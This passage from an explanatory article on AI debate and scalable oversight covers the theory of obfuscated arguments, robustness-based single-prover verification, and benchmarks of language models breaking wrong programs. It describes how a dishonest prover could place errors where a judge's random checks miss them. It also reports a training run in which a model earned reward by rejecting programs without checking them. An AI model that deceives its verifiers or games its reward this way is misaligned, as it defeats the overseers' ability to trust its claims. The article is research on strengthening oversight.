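
Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this question open. Li and colleagues' lower bound gives part of the answer, and it applies to other arguments as well as conjunctions. If the best way of splitting a claim has fractional block sensitivity ρ in each round, then any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim with constant probability. The bound applies to each claim separately, so no such protocol can do well even on one particular fragile argument. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate had made.

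For mathematical subclaims, a machine-checked proof could replace many human judgements. The proof assistant Lean, for example, checks each step mechanically, so a proof with a million steps could enter the debate as the single subclaim that Lean accepts a certain file. Bob can run Lean himself, and he can no longer spread his doubt over a million steps.

Alice would then have to write out the whole formal proof, as in doubly-efficient debate, though no person would have to read it. Someone would still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the ordinary claim. That is fairly easy for the proof behind the primality test. For Barnes's two jets of water, the debaters would first have to agree on a formal model of the pipes, and the dishonest one could start by disputing that model.

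## If an argument tolerates errors, is an opposing debater needed at all?

When an argument is stable, a false conclusion can't rest on a single hidden error. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob relies on this when he picks subclaims at random, which a judge could do without him. Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi develop this idea in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), using protocols with one prover and no opponent. The prover claims that a program, which may consult the human-judgement oracle many times, outputs "yes". The judge decides whether to accept after asking real people only a few questions.

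### Why older single-prover proofs don't carry over

Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a weak judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. His method turns logic into algebra. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which has the right value whenever x and y are 0 or 1.

Suppose the prover claims that the values of x + y − xy for the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 4, when the true total is 3. The judge asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1. The judge now picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates modulo 101. The two formulas agree only at 0, and at 5 the prover's formula gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover is now making a false claim about the sum over y at x = 5. After a similar step for y, the judge only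 has to work out x + y − xy at a single point, such as x = 5 and y = 7.

This last step fails if x and y determine which question the program puts to a person. There is a real question for each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, but none for x = 5 and y = 7.

### One wrong answer among many

Other techniques can't fully solve the problem. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults a black box if the judge makes far fewer queries than the computation does. This holds even if the judge can question the prover at length and the prover has limited computing power.

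*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the computation behind this result with a molecule that has to pass every test in a series of laboratory tests. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, and the prover's molecule fails one. The prover follows the honest procedure but replaces the failed result with a pass. Its messages are then the same as those an honest prover would send about a molecule that passed every test. The judge can detect the lie only by running the failed test, so running 100 tests chosen at random will reveal it 10% of the time. Cheating this way takes no more computation than honesty, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help.

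### How robustness removes the search

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the impossibility result by restricting which computations they verify. A computation is ε-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change.

Suppose a program asks a million questions and is robust for ε = 10%. To make it output a false "yes", the prover must give more than 100,000 wrong answers. If the judge picks 44 answers at random and asks people those questions, the chance of missing every wrong answer is below 0.9^44, or 0.97%. Any wrong answer is a short refutation of the prover's record, and random checking finds one in at most ten checks on average, without anyone having to know where the errors are.

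If a single wrong answer is enough to change the output, 44 checks have a 0.0044% chance of finding it. To reach 99%, the judge would have to check 990,000 answers.

The definition is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because changing one answer can change all the questions that follow. If the new questions get correct answers, only the deliberate change counts as an error. So a program can fail to be robust because of one early question that determines everything after it.

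The protocols also assume that the black box gives fixed answers and that an honest prover knows them. If people disagreed with an honest prover on 1% of questions, 44 checks would turn up at least one mismatch 36% of the time. A judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks.

### Holding the prover to its answers

Random checks work only if the prover commits to all its answers before the judge chooses which ones to check. Otherwise, the prover could answer those 44 questions correctly and never commit to answers for the rest.

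For provers with limited computation, Chen, Kalai and Xi use a hash tree. The prover hashes each question with its answer, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. It sends the root to the judge. To reveal an entry later, the prover supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, about 20 hashes for a list of a million entries. The judge then recomputes the root and checks that it matches.

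The prover must also show that its list describes a real run of the program. Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol can establish that the prover knows a list that matches the root, and that the program, given the listed answers, generates the listed questions and outputs "yes". The protocol works despite the black box because the box's supposed answers are now part of the list. The judge then opens 2/ε random entries and asks people those questions.

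As in refereed delegation, the guarantee depends on it being infeasible to find two lists with the same root, so here the difficulty of finding something that may exist helps the judge.

A prover with unlimited computation could find them, so for that case the prover sends checksums instead. Suppose there are ten true answers, with "yes" at positions 2, 5 and 9, and the checksum is the sum of those positions, 16. If the prover may change at most one answer, every change produces a different sum. For example, removing the "yes" at position 5 gives 11, and adding one at position 3 gives 19. The checksum therefore identifies which list the prover is using, among those that differ from the true answers in at most one place. The real checksums come from error-correcting codes and get longer as the number of tolerated changes grows.

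The judge then works backward. The first proof shows that the listed answers lead to "yes", and the judge looks at a few entries. The program's choice of those questions depends on earlier answers, so a second proof covers the level before, and so on until the judge reaches questions that depend only on the input. This would fail without checksums, because robustness protects the final output but not the choice of questions along the way. The prover could use slightly different versions of the earlier answers, depending on which entries the judge asked to see.

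### Query counts and soundness

The table shows the main results for a program with d levels of questions and a circuit of depth D (the length of its longest chain of gates), omitting logarithmic factors and the overhead of making errors rarer.

| Setting | Sound against | Queries to the black box | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance (Theorem 4.1) | Any prover | 1/ε | D |
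| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers (Theorem 4.5) | Any prover | d/ε | d·D |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers (Theorem 4.10) | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | constant |
| Black box is a low-degree polynomial (Theorem 5.4) | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n |

Theorem 4.10 guarantees only that a false claim passes with probability at most one half, so the judge has to repeat the protocol to be more certain.

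The protocols that are sound against any prover reduce the number of human answers needed, but they don't always reduce how much the judge has to read. In Theorem 4.1, message length grows with ε·D times the number of questions. With a million questions, ε = 10% and D = 100, the messages are longer than the full list of answers. But a program that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the judge can run the protocol with ε = 0.1%. This shrinks the part of the messages that grows with ε by a factor of 100, but it requires 100 times as many human answers.

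The last row replaces the robustness requirement with a condition on the black box. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the program's questions and another that encodes the answers, and the judge compares them at one random point. A single wrong answer makes the second polynomial wrong at nearly every point, so one query almost always exposes it. This works for databases, which can always be encoded as such polynomials, but not for human judgement, because the random point is usually something like x = 5 and y = 7, which doesn't correspond to any question a person could be asked.

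### Certificates and signatures

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) replaces the conversation with a short certificate that the prover can update as the computation continues. The certificate works for robust computations that use limited memory, and the judge keeps a secret key that hides which answers it will check. The paper also proves that if the public parameters are short and the check is public and deterministic, a few queries aren't enough to verify even a simple majority vote. Roughly speaking, this is because a prover that can work out which answers the judge will check can give those truthfully and lie about the rest.

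A judge can check a fragile computation if whoever answers its questions also signs each answer digitally. The prover then shows that it used only signed answers, so the judge doesn't need to make any queries. Chiesa and colleagues present this as an alternative that relies on trust in the signer instead of on an honest opponent or robustness. But if the black box is a person, that person has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, which is the work that debate was supposed to save.

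### Robustness compared with stability

Robustness depends on the number of wrong answers in the whole computation, with each one weighted equally. ρ-stability applies to one split at a time and limits how far uncertainty about the subclaims can affect the conclusion.

For a single split, robustness is the stricter condition. If overturning the conclusion always takes more than a fraction ε of the answers, ρ is below 1/ε. In the earlier example of 200 supporting studies out of 300, where ρ is 4, overturning the conclusion takes errors in a sixth of the answers. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a program checks a proof of 1,000 steps and reports that the proof is wrong because step 412 fails. Here ρ is 1, but changing one answer changes the output, so the program isn't robust even for ε = 0.1%. (The prover could get round this by naming step 412 and having the judge check only that step.)

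With many levels of splitting, a single prover differs from a debater mainly in how much it has to compute. Suppose there are ten levels, and each claim is decided by a majority of its 99 subclaims, all of them true. Overturning the conclusion takes 50 wrong answers out of 99 at every level, or one in 926 of the answers at the bottom, so a judge who checks at random needs up to about 926 checks on average to find an error. Bob needs about as many debates in Li and colleagues' protocol, because ρ^10 is also 926. But a single prover has to work out all 9 × 10^19 answers at the bottom, whereas a debater who can judge larger claims directly has to state only 990 subclaims per debate.

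Neither condition helps with a long proof in which every step must hold. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. In such a proof, redundancy guards against accidental errors but not against a dishonest prover, which can place all its wrong answers on one step. With 1,000 steps, one wrong answer in 1,000 overturns the conclusion. If the program asks 101 people about each step, 51 wrong answers out of 101,000 are enough, which is an even smaller fraction.

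UK AISI warns that human judges tend to share biases, which repetition doesn't correct. It also expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point, such as an early step that spells out what the question means. In the caffeine review, that could be whether "learning" means exam results. A wrong answer there counts as one error even if it changes many later questions, so it breaks robustness too.

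### The case against debate, and a reply

Doubly-efficient debate answers Chen, Kalai and Xi's objection about equal abilities, but not their objections that one side has to be truthful and that the models need the right incentives. If both models overlook an error, or both gain from leaving it unchallenged, the false claim stands. A single-prover protocol doesn't have this weakness because, as long as the computation is robust, the judge will probably reject a false claim however the prover behaves.

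A defender of debate can reply that an opponent is most useful where robustness fails. With a full transcript, Bob can find even one wrong answer in a million. Somebody also has to justify the assumption of robustness, because a judge who wrongly believes a computation is robust may accept a false claim with no opponent to object. Debate is also meant to make debaters truthful through its rewards instead of assuming that they already are.

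The reply is weaker for tasks that nobody knows how to write as a program. Chen, Kalai and Xi list these among their open problems, but full-transcript debate also needs a known program. They also leave it to future experiments to establish which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

A judge might be able to use both methods. In the caffeine review, an opponent could point out the few questions on which everything else depends, such as what counts as learning, and people could answer those directly. Random checks would then be enough for the thousands of judgements about individual studies, if the conclusion holds by a wide margin.

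## How well do language models find refutations that are known to exist?

On the programming site Codeforces, contestants can earn extra points by "hacking" other people's programs, which means finding an input on which a program gives the wrong output. Such an input is a short refutation of the claim that the program is correct, and a computer can check it by running the program. If a person has already found one, a language model that can't find any has missed a refutation that is known to exist.

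### Breaking wrong programs

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from wrong programs from Codeforces. The model is given a problem and a wrong solution, and writes a short program that prints an input. The input counts as a refutation if it obeys the rules of the problem and makes the wrong solution give a different answer from a correct one.

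They started with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They dropped the easiest ones and those that a simple comparison of outputs can't grade, and picked one wrong solution for each of the remaining 403, preferring solutions that had passed many tests. They then removed 58 that failed under random testing and 21 that contained a planted error, which left 324. The planted errors, perhaps bait for hackers, affect the output only if one unlikely number appears in the input. Random testing would almost never hit that number, but anyone who reads the code can see it. (In the earlier example of a program that deletes files, the code contains only the hash of the harmful input, so reading it doesn't help.)

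OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, did best, breaking 8.6% of the programs with plain instructions and 8.9% after seeing worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 also reached 8.6% when it could run code before answering. Showing o3-mini a correct solution to the same problem raised its score only to 9.3%, or about 30 programs instead of 28. The two best models averaged about 4% on programs that had passed all the tests the problem's authors wrote and that a person later broke.

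Sinha and colleagues used o3-mini's reported contest rating and the problems' difficulty ratings to estimate that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. They didn't measure this rate directly, but concluded from it that refuting a wrong solution can be harder for a model than finding a right one. Their filtering also widened the gap between solving and refuting, because it removed programs that were easy to break but removed only the very easiest problems. If the 58 programs that failed under random testing had stayed in and o3-mini had broken them all, its refutation score would have been about 23%.

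The highest score came from DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, when its guesses were checked against a correct solution. Sinha and colleagues had models write a generator of random inputs aimed at the suspected flaw, and ran it for up to two minutes against that solution. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the programs this way, up from 2.4% with plain instructions. When it had to write its own slow but simple solution for the comparison, it broke only 4.0%. Across the models, 35% of the searches without a supplied solution ended with an input that refuted nothing, usually because the model's own solution was wrong. So models often fail on REFUTE because they don't know the correct output, not just because they search too narrowly.

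### Scores from 2026

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, UOJ-Bench, built from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where users can try to break programs that already have a full score. Its hard set contains 1,046 programs that passed all the standard tests before a user broke them. Its easy set contains 479 programs that fail the standard tests.

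In a single attempt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview broke 44.2% of the hard set and 61.4% of the easy set. GPT-5 broke 38.2% and 51.8%. When Xu and colleagues asked the same models to solve problems from the site, Gemini solved 38.8% and GPT-5 solved 24.0%. All eight models in the comparison had a higher success rate at breaking the hard programs than at solving the problems, the reverse of what Sinha and colleagues reported. Both rates were measured this time, but the comparison still isn't exact because the set of problems to solve also includes every problem from the site's own contests, which are often extremely difficult.

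More attempts help a lot. Gemini broke 93 of a random sample of 100 hard programs when it had up to 100 attempts at each. If every attempt at every program had a 44% chance of success, five attempts at each would have broken about 95, so the chance of success must vary widely between programs. For the seven that Gemini never broke, the chance was probably no more than a few percent per attempt, because even at 3%, all 100 attempts would fail only about one time in 20.

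Xu and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that some of these programs go wrong only on a very specific kind of input. Others make random choices as they run, and constructing an input that defeats them is computationally hard even for expert programmers. Telling the model why its last attempt had failed barely helped. Over ten turns, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did about as well with this feedback as with ten independent attempts. Xu and colleagues estimate that running the search on the site's roughly 100,000 submissions a year would cost around $100,000, while the existing tests cost less than $500.

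The newest scores come from Deng, Li and colleagues' *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026). They ran the same programs on their own copy of the judge, where GPT-OSS-120B broke 20.1% of the hard set. Xu and colleagues had measured 20.2%, so the two papers' results seem comparable. GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% in one attempt and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%, both well above Gemini's 44.2% in June. Deng and colleagues also built a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. GPT-5.5 broke 92.0% of the wrong programs in its harder half.

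Most of the refutations were short. Deng and colleagues also trained their own model, Arbiter, and between 66% and 89% of the valid inputs it produced were smaller than a kilobyte, depending on the benchmark.

### Recognising a wrong program without breaking it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. Saunders and colleagues drew attention to this gap in 2022, in work on models that critique summaries. Deng and colleagues' test makes the gap measurable for programs, because the model must give both a verdict on each program and an input that breaks it.

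| Model | Wrong programs it rejects (UOJ-Bench, hard) | Wrong programs it breaks (UOJ-Bench, hard) | Correct programs it accepts (USACO-Judge, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 87.6% | 10.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, can run code | 67.4% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training) | 83.4% | 50.7% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 75.7% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 89.9% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

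Most of the huge gap in the first row is misleading, because Qwen without tools rejects nearly every program, including three quarters of the correct ones on the other benchmark. When it can run code, it rejects fewer wrong programs but breaks almost three times as many as before. This change would count as a decline on a test that contained only wrong programs and scored only the verdicts.

GPT-5.5 rejects 89.9% of the hard wrong programs but breaks only 77.0%, so it calls about 135 programs wrong without finding an input that makes them fail. Bob is in the same position when he knows that a claim is false but can't find the refutation. Some of these rejections are probably lucky guesses, though, because GPT-5.5 also rejects about a fifth of the correct programs. Claude mostly fails by accepting wrong programs. It accepts about a quarter of them, but when it tries to break one, it succeeds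 about 89% of the time.

Deng and colleagues' training of Arbiter suggests that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't teach a model to search for refutations. In a trial run, they rewarded only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without checking them. It went from running code about five times per program to less than once, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, three quarters of the reward for a wrong program depended on finding an input that broke it. This raised the share of wrong programs the model broke, across both benchmarks, from 40.6% to 62.7%.

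A model can also explain a bug correctly and still fail to trigger it. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right, the accompanying input broke the program 71.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% when the diagnosis was wrong or empty. For the other 28% of correct diagnoses, a debater would have to win with the explanation alone. That might convince a judge who can read the code, but a judge who can only run the program could not check it.

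### The first wrong step in a proof

Finding the first error in a written proof takes less searching than finding an input that makes a program fail, because a 20-step proof has only 20 places where that error can be, while a program may have more possible inputs than anyone could try. A model that picks the wrong step has either accepted the faulty step or objected to a sound one before it.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level problems. The model had to name the first wrong step or say that the proof was correct. GPT-5.4 was exactly right on 72.3% of the olympiad proofs and 75.0% of the university proofs. These scores include proofs without errors, so they don't show exactly how often the model finds a known error.

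Wang and colleagues raised the scores to 81.4% and 84.5%, a gain of 32 olympiad proofs and 19 university proofs, by having the proof assistant Lean check selected steps. Lean checks can mislead in two ways. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, Lean may confirm c by deriving it from a another way, even though b is false. The translation into Lean may also drop an assumption or change the claim, so that Lean proves something the author never wrote. Their system, FaithSieve, therefore splits the proof into very small steps and uses a language model to score how faithfully each Lean statement matches the original. Because Lean checks take a lot of computation, the system first rates how suspicious each small step is, then formally checks only the earliest suspicious one and a few steps around it, so it can still miss an error in a step that looks correct.

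*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 AI-written proofs in research mathematics that professional mathematicians refereed. Thirteen of the proofs are flawed, with 24 known errors in total. There are so few errors that finding one more or one fewer changes a model's score by about four percentage points.

### Errors that people had missed

Xu and colleagues also tested models on 5,060 programs that had full scores and no known failure. Some of these programs may be correct, so failing to break one doesn't show that a model missed a refutation, but each success is a refutation that nobody had recorded. With many attempts per program, GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them, or over 500 programs. The site's judge confirmed each success by checking that the input was legal and comparing the program's output with that of a reference solution.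 Xu and colleagues also made sure that the reference solutions were right on the new inputs. They had sampled more from problems with many past hacks, so the share of wrong programs is probably lower among all full-score submissions than in this sample.

Arbiter also broke some programs that had passed all the official Olympiad tests, and Deng and colleagues document two of these cases. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that similarly exposed wrong solutions marked as correct in existing collections of programs.

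FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had reviewed the set, Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, having found errors in 42% of them. The human review supports the AI's general finding, but the two figures don't show what share of the flawed problems the AI caught, because the first counts only fatal errors and the second counts errors of any kind, whoever found them.

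### Training a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate is supposed to work even when Bob can't find the error, as long as he can learn to give good probabilities. Guan and Hou tried to train both roles. Their debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, which covers passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice starts each debate by claiming that a particular answer is correct.

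Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a small language model. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided whether the last claim was true. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every round of debates and Alice only every fifth round, and updating Bob more often fits the theory. They trained Bob to lower his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). They trained Alice using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

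Some of the worst peaks in Bob's Brier score disappeared early on, but the score never improved steadily, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she hardly changed from the original model. Runs with three-billion- and eight-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a printed debate from the three-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims have little to do with the claims they should support, and Bob answers close to 50% every time, even though he can see the passage.

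Guan and Hou relate these results to four assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What they measured | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | Brier score | Large swings and no consistent improvement |
| Alice's splits are stable | Whether subclaims stay relevant to the claim above | Subclaims drift away from it |
| Each debater learns a best reply | Alice's reward and how far she moves from the original model | Reward near zero or negative, almost no movement |
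| The final judge is reliable | Agreement between repeated verdicts | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

The second row doesn't really test its assumption, because an argument can be perfectly coherent and still collapse if one step is wrong.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't turn into behaviour that models can learn through this kind of training, and that the failures are structural and not a result of scale. Yet they list small models and shallow debates among the limitations that probably contributed. Too little training is a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. Alice is updated once every five rounds, so at most 20 times in 100 rounds. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the debaters converge to degenerate strategies, but a model that has hardly moved from its starting point hasn't converged. They themselves think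 that a frozen Alice would have behaved much the same.

Scale may also explain Bob's results. If a model can't tell whether a statement about a long passage is true, it can't do much better than to give every statement the same probability, whatever the rewards are. The larger models failed too, which is some evidence against this explanation, but eight billion parameters is still small and the run was short.

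They also changed the protocol. Their description omits Alice's bet on whether a probability is too high or too low, and the reward she earns when Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds. They let Bob give separate probabilities for the subclaims, as if these were independent. As the example with ten subclaims showed, that can cost him money even when each estimate is reasonable. Brown-Cohen and Irving expected that a working training method might have to depart from the protocol as written, but they listed the consistency reward among the features to investigate, and an experiment without that reward can't show whether it works.

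Bob also learned from labels on individual subclaims, whereas in the original protocol a person judges only the last one. This change should have made his task easier, so his failure to improve suggests a problem with the model or the labels. The labels are a plausible cause. According to Guan and Hou, the verdict on the last claim also determined the labels of the claims above it, but a true subclaim can easily sit below a false claim, especially when the two are barely related.

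Guan and Hou's plan for future work would help separate these explanations. They would first make sure that the labels are reliable and the splits coherent, then train Bob on a fixed set of subclaims, and only then train Alice. If Bob can't become calibrated on fixed subclaims with reliable labels, the debate isn't the cause of the failure. They also planned to compare the protocol with a model that answers directly and with an ordinary debate, but the paper doesn't report results for either or say how often the debates reached the right answer. Since the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden errors, the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments, as Guan and Hou acknowledge.

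### Barnes and Irving on designing a better experiment

Irving noted that most debate experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes's remedy was to require very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

Showing that debate improves judges' accuracy can take far more debates than showing that it is reliable. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,500 judgements with debate and 1,500 without. But 30 debates with no wrong verdicts would be good evidence of reliability above 90%, because a method that is right 90% of the time makes no mistakes in 30 debates only 4% of the time. With so few debates, each can last for hours. Requiring high reliability also makes failures harder to overlook, since a method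 can raise average accuracy by five points and still give the wrong verdict in every debate where someone uses an obfuscated argument.

Irving agreed that getting the design right was essential, and said he had recently told Pfau that a high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments. In reply to another reader, he added that the two debaters have to be similar and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. Otherwise Alice may know where the flaw is and hide it, which is a different problem from an error that neither of them can find.

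Programs like those in UOJ-Bench could supply part of such a dataset. Experimenters could choose wrong programs that the debaters reject but can't break after many attempts, and mix them with correct programs of similar length and difficulty. Alice would argue in each debate that the program is correct. The experimenters would have an input that breaks each wrong program, so they would know which verdicts were mistakes. They would need the correct programs to detect a judge who rejects every long argument.
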